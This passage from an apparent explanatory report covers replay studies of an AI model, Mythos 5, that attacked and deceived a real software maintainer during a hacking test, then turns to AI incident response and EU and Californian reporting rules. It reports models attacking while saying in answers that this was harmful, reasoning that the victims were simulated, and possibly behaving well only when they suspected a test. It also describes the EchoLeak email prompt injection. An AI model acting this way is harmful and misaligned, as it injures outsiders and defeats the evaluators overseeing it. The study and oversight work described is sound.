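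3. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up realistic results for its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

They did 25 runs per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. "Attacking" includes preparing an attack, and 25 runs at each level are too few to rule out a stopping rate as high as 11%. Still, the clarifications changed the model's answers much more than its behaviour.

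The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the order stopped it in the other 22. The clarifications had already told the model that the maintainers were out of scope, so the order itself probably made the difference. Mythos 5 seems to have been far more likely to follow a plain instruction than to infer from the facts that it should not attack.

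The package-upload incident left open whether Mythos 5 kept calling the internet simulated merely because its context was full of its own earlier claims. AISI had removed such claims from the neutrally worded summary, and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. But the summary still listed the attack plan under "next steps", so the edited notes were contradictory. In one of the three runs that ignored the order, the model discussed the contradiction in its reasoning before it went on. Some of this persistence may come from following a to-do list, but not all of it, since Claude Opus 5.5 received the same notes and never attacked.

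### Answers that don't match actions

Six of the seven models in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

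These models did not necessarily know they were doing harm when they attacked. A hacking task doesn't prompt a model to consider harm the way a direct question about harm does, so a model could have had all the information it needed to recognize the harm and never used it. Depending on the model, the reasoning explicitly discussed harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs where the model attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They say they would need details of the training to check this.

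Either way, the result suggests that interviewing an agent is an unreliable way to predict what it will do. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and then continue the attack from the same notes.

### Fifteen bad arguments

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it usually gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and had Opus 5 look for them in the models' answers. These are four of the arguments, with how often Mythos 5 used them:

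| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme |
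| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The arguments also all supported the same conclusion; the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is finishing the task.

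The one-sidedness is suggestive, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and a poor argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. Some of the arguments may also be weak evidence rather than worthless. For example, if every staged project contained an instruction file for an AI assistant and only half of real ones did, finding the file would double the odds that the project was staged. A useful check would be to code the arguments from an exercise where the maintainer was simulated and see whether the bad ones then pointed towards "real".

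Asking the same questions after every turn gives better evidence. As the attack went on in the runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. The researchers had Opus 5 review the command results from each run without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a connection in one. So Mythos 5's answers tended to move in the opposite direction from the evidence. This finding depends on Opus 5's judgement, but much less on anyone's view of a particular argument.

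### A hundred other exercises

A single transcript might be a freak. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which started with a summary of long, failed attempts at a permitted target. They counted how often a model went on to try to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at why it held back when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
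|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

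GPT-6 Astra appears in this table but not in the main results of the replay experiments. In 89% of its runs on the 100 exercises, it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model may attack more freely in an environment it has identified as fake than it would on the real internet, so Järviniemi and colleagues weren't confident enough to compare its replays with those of other models. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24% of runs, and every other model did so in under 10%.

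Astra's 32% still matters, because its instructions did not permit those attacks even in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model has called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5, for example, had described a real person as simulated.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic focused on the same run. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, so they did not reach agreement entirely independently. Anthropic judged the incident about as serious as the package upload, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first, but its deception of real people went further than anything Anthropic had seen from its models.

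Anthropic replayed the transcript from several points without real internet access. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Replays started | Transcript unchanged | Transcript edited |
|---|---|---|
| before the attack | 83% began it | 13% began it |
| during the attack | 2% stopped | 5% stopped |

For the early replays, Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. For the later ones, its edits showed that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that an attack gathers "momentum", and had concluded the same about the package upload.

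Different starting points explain much of the apparent conflict between the fall from 83% to 13% and AISI's finding that 16 clarifications did nothing. AISI's replays began with the attack already under way, and Anthropic's edits also did little from that point. The type of edit differed too, since AISI changed facts in a summary while Anthropic put a worry into the model's own reasoning. Adding AISI's clarifications to a summary from before the attack would show whether the timing or the type of edit mattered more.

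Anthropic acknowledges that these replays, like its reruns of the package upload, relied on simulated command results and on grading by language models. The other models Anthropic tested had to continue a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, and a model might behave differently in a situation it had got itself into. AISI's replays share this last problem, but its 100 exercises largely avoid it because they don't start from any tested model's work.

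### Better training, or a recognised test?

Both teams found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer Claude models did much better. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, newer models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 started the attack at most 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit training, because the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment.

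That possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs on the 100 exercises. Even when the researchers asked it what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment only 45% of the time. The researchers' reading of the replay transcripts suggested that such suspicions partly explained why Opus 5.5 did so well.

This suspicion differs from Astra's and biases the results the other way. A model that thinks its victims are fake may attack more than it would in real life, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may attack less. A score of zero could therefore come from a model that always respects limits or from one that respects them only when it expects an examiner.

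A rough calculation shows how much work test awareness would have to do. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did:

attack rate = (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test) × 60%

To reach Opus 5's rate of 1%, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. If it suspected one less often, something else must also have improved. The written reasoning can't show how often it suspected a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

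Besides measuring awareness more carefully, evaluators need to measure its effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looks at audits in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to check whether a model's awareness of a test influenced a choice. Strong signs of this appeared in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

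The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests a more direct test. Researchers could subtract the direction that represents "this is a test" from a newer model's activations and run the 100 exercises again. An attack rate that stayed near zero would be good evidence that better training explains the improvement, while a rise towards 60% would suggest that the model had been cautious mostly because it thought it was being tested. AISI's study relied on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, none of which can distinguish between these explanations.

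Replays also can't show where Mythos 5's tendency came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, but they call their evidence indirect and don't have the training data to check. They are sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. More replays could give more precise attack rates for new runs in a simulation, but they couldn't establish what Mythos 5 had concluded about the maintainer in July, when the maintainer and the internet were real.

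## What the gap does to incident response

AISI stopped its test runs within an hour of noticing strange traffic, then took almost three months to publish a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked. Engineers responding to an incident usually detect, contain, reproduce, diagnose and fix the problem, then verify the fix and report what happened. They can contain a language model's failure without knowing its cause, as AISI did, but most of the later steps become less certain.

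### Detecting and containing a wrong answer

Monitoring software detects errors, and the refund promise didn't cause one. The server that sent it would have returned "200 OK", the standard web code for success. LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026), a guide for engineering managers, says such failures often affect one group of customers. In its example, a fault affects 3% of requests, mostly from one group, and changes the overall quality score by less than the score's normal variation. No alarm goes off, and the company hears about the fault from the staff who look after that group.

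LeadDev recommends continuously scoring a sample of live replies and reporting the scores separately for each customer group. If a language model does the scoring, people should first compare its scores with their own. The shop could also write ordinary code that searches replies for promises of money and checks the purchase date, but this would catch only failures somebody had anticipated.

The shop can contain an incident without knowing what caused it. It can switch the assistant off, pass refund questions to a person or restore last week's prompt. xAI and OpenAI took similar steps in 2025 before publishing any account of the cause. LeadDev advises companies not to launch an AI feature until the engineer on call can disable it alone, without releasing new code. The team should also rehearse disabling it.

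Limits outside the model can contain a failure before anyone notices it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes security researchers' argument that engineers should treat an agent's model as an untrusted component and enforce the important rules in the system around it. The shop's payment software could reject any refund after 30 days, whatever the assistant had promised. This would stop the payment, but the customer would still have the promise in writing, and Air Canada had to pay a customer over a similar promise.

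Many companies rely on a person to approve the model's outputs. LeadDev suspects that reviewers who approve more than about 95% of outputs aren't really checking them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if only 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. But LeadDev is right that a company should measure how many bad outputs its reviewers catch. It could do this by planting some.

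### Reproducing and diagnosing it

An engineer who replays the customer's message three times has a 44% chance of seeing no forbidden refund, since each run has a 76% chance of not producing one. It takes 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. LeadDev suggests that teams search their records for complaints they closed as "could not reproduce", because some may be real faults that are still present. It also advises them to store the full details of each request when it happens, so that they depend less on repeating it.

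For diagnosis, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
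- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did, such as overlooking an input or misjudging what it meant. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

The refund could involve all three groups: training that rewarded pleasing replies, the remark about the bag, and a failure to apply the 30-day rule. The groups are useful because they call for different repairs by different people. The shop can change the context, but only the model's developer can change its training. The last group explains the least, because "the assistant failed to apply the rule" mostly restates the complaint.

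The shop's engineers don't need a complete diagnosis. Once reruns have shown that a change lowers the refund rate, the engineers can make the repair without first finding out why the model responds to the remark as it does. They can investigate that later or not at all.

### No failures in 300 runs

A repair to the receipt program changes one function, and the engineer can list every place that calls it. A new sentence in the assistant's prompt becomes part of the input for every reply, including replies about delivery times. Retraining is even harder to confine because it changes weights that the model uses for many other tasks. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which some targeted edits to a model's weights lowered its scores on several benchmarks.

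The engineers therefore have to test whether a fix worked and what else it changed. LeadDev would ban "we improved the prompt" from incident reviews unless the change comes with a test case that fails before it and passes after it. That is a good rule, but one pass proves little when the system's output is partly random. The unrepaired assistant would pass a single replay of the customer's message 76% of the time, so the engineers need to compare pass rates before and after the change over many replays.

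Suppose they rewrite the refund rule, replay the message 300 times and see no forbidden refunds. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, they solve

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%. If the shop receives 10,000 messages like this one in a year, it could still promise about 100 forbidden refunds. In general, n clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to roughly 3/n, so the engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to 0.1%.

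If they try ten versions of the rule and each has a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure. A version that passes may just have been lucky, so they should test it again with new runs.

Engineers also learn little about other messages by replaying one message 300 times. The next customer may want to return boots they have worn once. Spreading the runs over many real requests would be better, because the 1% limit would then apply to requests of that kind.

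The test should also include customers who are entitled to a refund. Suppose the assistant wrongly refused 3 of 300 valid requests before the change and 18 of 300 after it. Wrongful refusals have risen from 1% to 6%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference. The new wording has stopped one fault but caused another, which a test of only late returns would have missed.

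### Several causes in ordinary software too

Some safety researchers would object that this contrast makes errors in ordinary software seem easier to trace than they are. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, and the engineer John Allspaw have argued that complex systems fail when several faults combine, and that people pick out one "root cause" only afterwards. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes two website failures that support this view, neither of which involved a language model.

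In one incident, a whole site slowed down before dawn. Engineers switched to a different group of servers, which didn't help, and some blamed the cache. About an hour in, after the errors had stopped by themselves, somebody remembered that the company had changed its backups earlier in the week. They now ran between two data centres over a link that also carried the site's other traffic, and nothing limited how much of the link they could use. The change did no visible harm until the weekly backup started. Either restoring the old arrangement or limiting the backups' share of the link would have prevented the slowdown.

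In the other case, a small share of requests disappeared. Engineers had added a routing rule to send some traffic to test machines, and it reactivated an old rule that sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. The errors stopped when an engineer removed both rules. Nobody could say for certain why the two rules, which should have been independent, had interacted.

These engineers acted before they were sure of the cause, and in the second case they never fully explained the fault they repaired. The objection is therefore right about single root causes. It also weakens the claim that only language models produce surprising side effects, because a harmless-looking routing rule produced them too.

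But people had written both routing rules and the software that applied them. An engineer with enough time could have read that software, formed a theory about how the rules interacted and tested it. For the refund, the engineers can measure how much the customer's remark and the rule's position contributed. But to find out why the model gives the remark so much influence, they have no code to read, only the model's weights and partial tools for interpreting them. A failure in ordinary software can also have many causes, but engineers can usually trace each one further back.

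LeadDev accepts that the root cause of a model's failure often can't be recovered and suggests that reviews grade the team's response instead. A team can measure how long it took to notice and contain the problem, and whether the off switch worked, without knowing why the model failed. This is sensible as long as teams still do the reruns that might find a cause.

### Who holds the evidence

The shop has the customer's message, its own instructions and the order record. The developer has the weights, the training data and the model's change history, but may know nothing about the shop's refund policy. Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents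 or the later processing that shaped the result. The service may also change without the company doing anything, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

Researchers had been proposing better records for some time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommended activity logs so that investigators could trace harm back to its source, and noted that they might have to combine the logs of several agents. Ezell and colleagues are more specific about what belongs in a report and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

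| | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | logs with private details removed | full inputs and outputs of every component, with times |
| Model and system | exact version, temperature, random seed | changes to training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding code |
| Tools | name, version and what the tool can do | what the agent did with it, any errors, and its state before and after |

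Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of missing evidence. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices describe the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as a request from the user, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to see Copilot's written reasoning and the history of its defences. This would help, although they acknowledge that written reasoning may not match what produced the action.

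Full logs are expensive to store and contain private information. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if the content broke its rules. Some approved customers can arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a complaint about a refund from the day before, but OpenAI took months to trace why its models mentioned goblins so often. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store logs longer for agents in riskier jobs, such as making purchases.

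An investigator who wants to rerun an incident needs access to the model as well as the logs. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure programmes to give investigators this access, either on the developers' premises or through special interfaces. In 2026 outsiders still depended largely on the companies' consent for access. METR got access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff through an agreement with the company, and AISI had suspicions about what Mythos 5's training had rewarded but could not check them.

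The EU has given the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. Under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it and preserve data about it, and can appoint independent experts. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would not cover a small shop's assistant built on another company's model.

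### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The duty falls on the deployer, such as a bank using a credit model, rather than on the model's developer. The bank must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It could probably do much of this by describing how it used the model's score, even if nobody could say why the model produced it. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers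 to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules on logging and supplier agreements. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says the rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

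Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to property. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

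This test concerns the link from the system to the harm, so a provider can meet it without explaining the output. If a faulty dosage recommendation injures a patient, the recommendation and the medical record may establish the link before anyone finds out why the model recommended that dose. Draft guidance from the European Commission, as summarised in Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, counts wrong classifications and unexpected behaviour among the possible malfunctions, so the fault does not have to be a crash.

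Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Editing the live prompt line by line to see what happens might break this rule, but replaying the incident on a saved copy probably wouldn't. Engineers rushing to contain a failure therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to save the prompt and model version first.

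It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The Omnibus doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, and the Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules due for delay.

### Reports with the cause unknown

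Separate EU rules already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can comply by following a voluntary code, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer's first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model involved, and the root cause analysis can come later. Developers update an open case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

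Under the code, developers' final report should include a root cause analysis covering the inputs and other factors that contributed to the model's output, but only "to the best of their knowledge". They must record whatever they don't yet know. The code also counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm and reduce the risk. That seems realistic, although it means a case can close without an explanation of the model's behaviour.

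California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, and covers critical safety incidents such as loss of control over a model. According to the text published by CounselStack, a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more, but they don't have to.

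| Rule | First report due | What the first report must say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | within 2, 10 or 15 days | the system at least probably led to the harm |
| EU code for general-purpose models | within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | the chain of events, as far as the developer knows it |
| California's SB 53 | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | nothing |

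All three let a company report before it understands why its model acted as it did. This is sensible, because a company that has to name a cause within days may name the wrong one. In July 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of the package upload within a week of finding it, though it wasn't required to explain the cause that quickly, and it had to withdraw part of the explanation in September. The EU code's monthly updates give a company an obvious place to make such a correction, whereas SB 53 leaves corrections to the developer.

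Outsiders will learn little from California's reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of a report are unclear. The state's first public summary, due on January 1, 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out names, so it may show how many there were but can't be used to check a company's explanation of any one of them.
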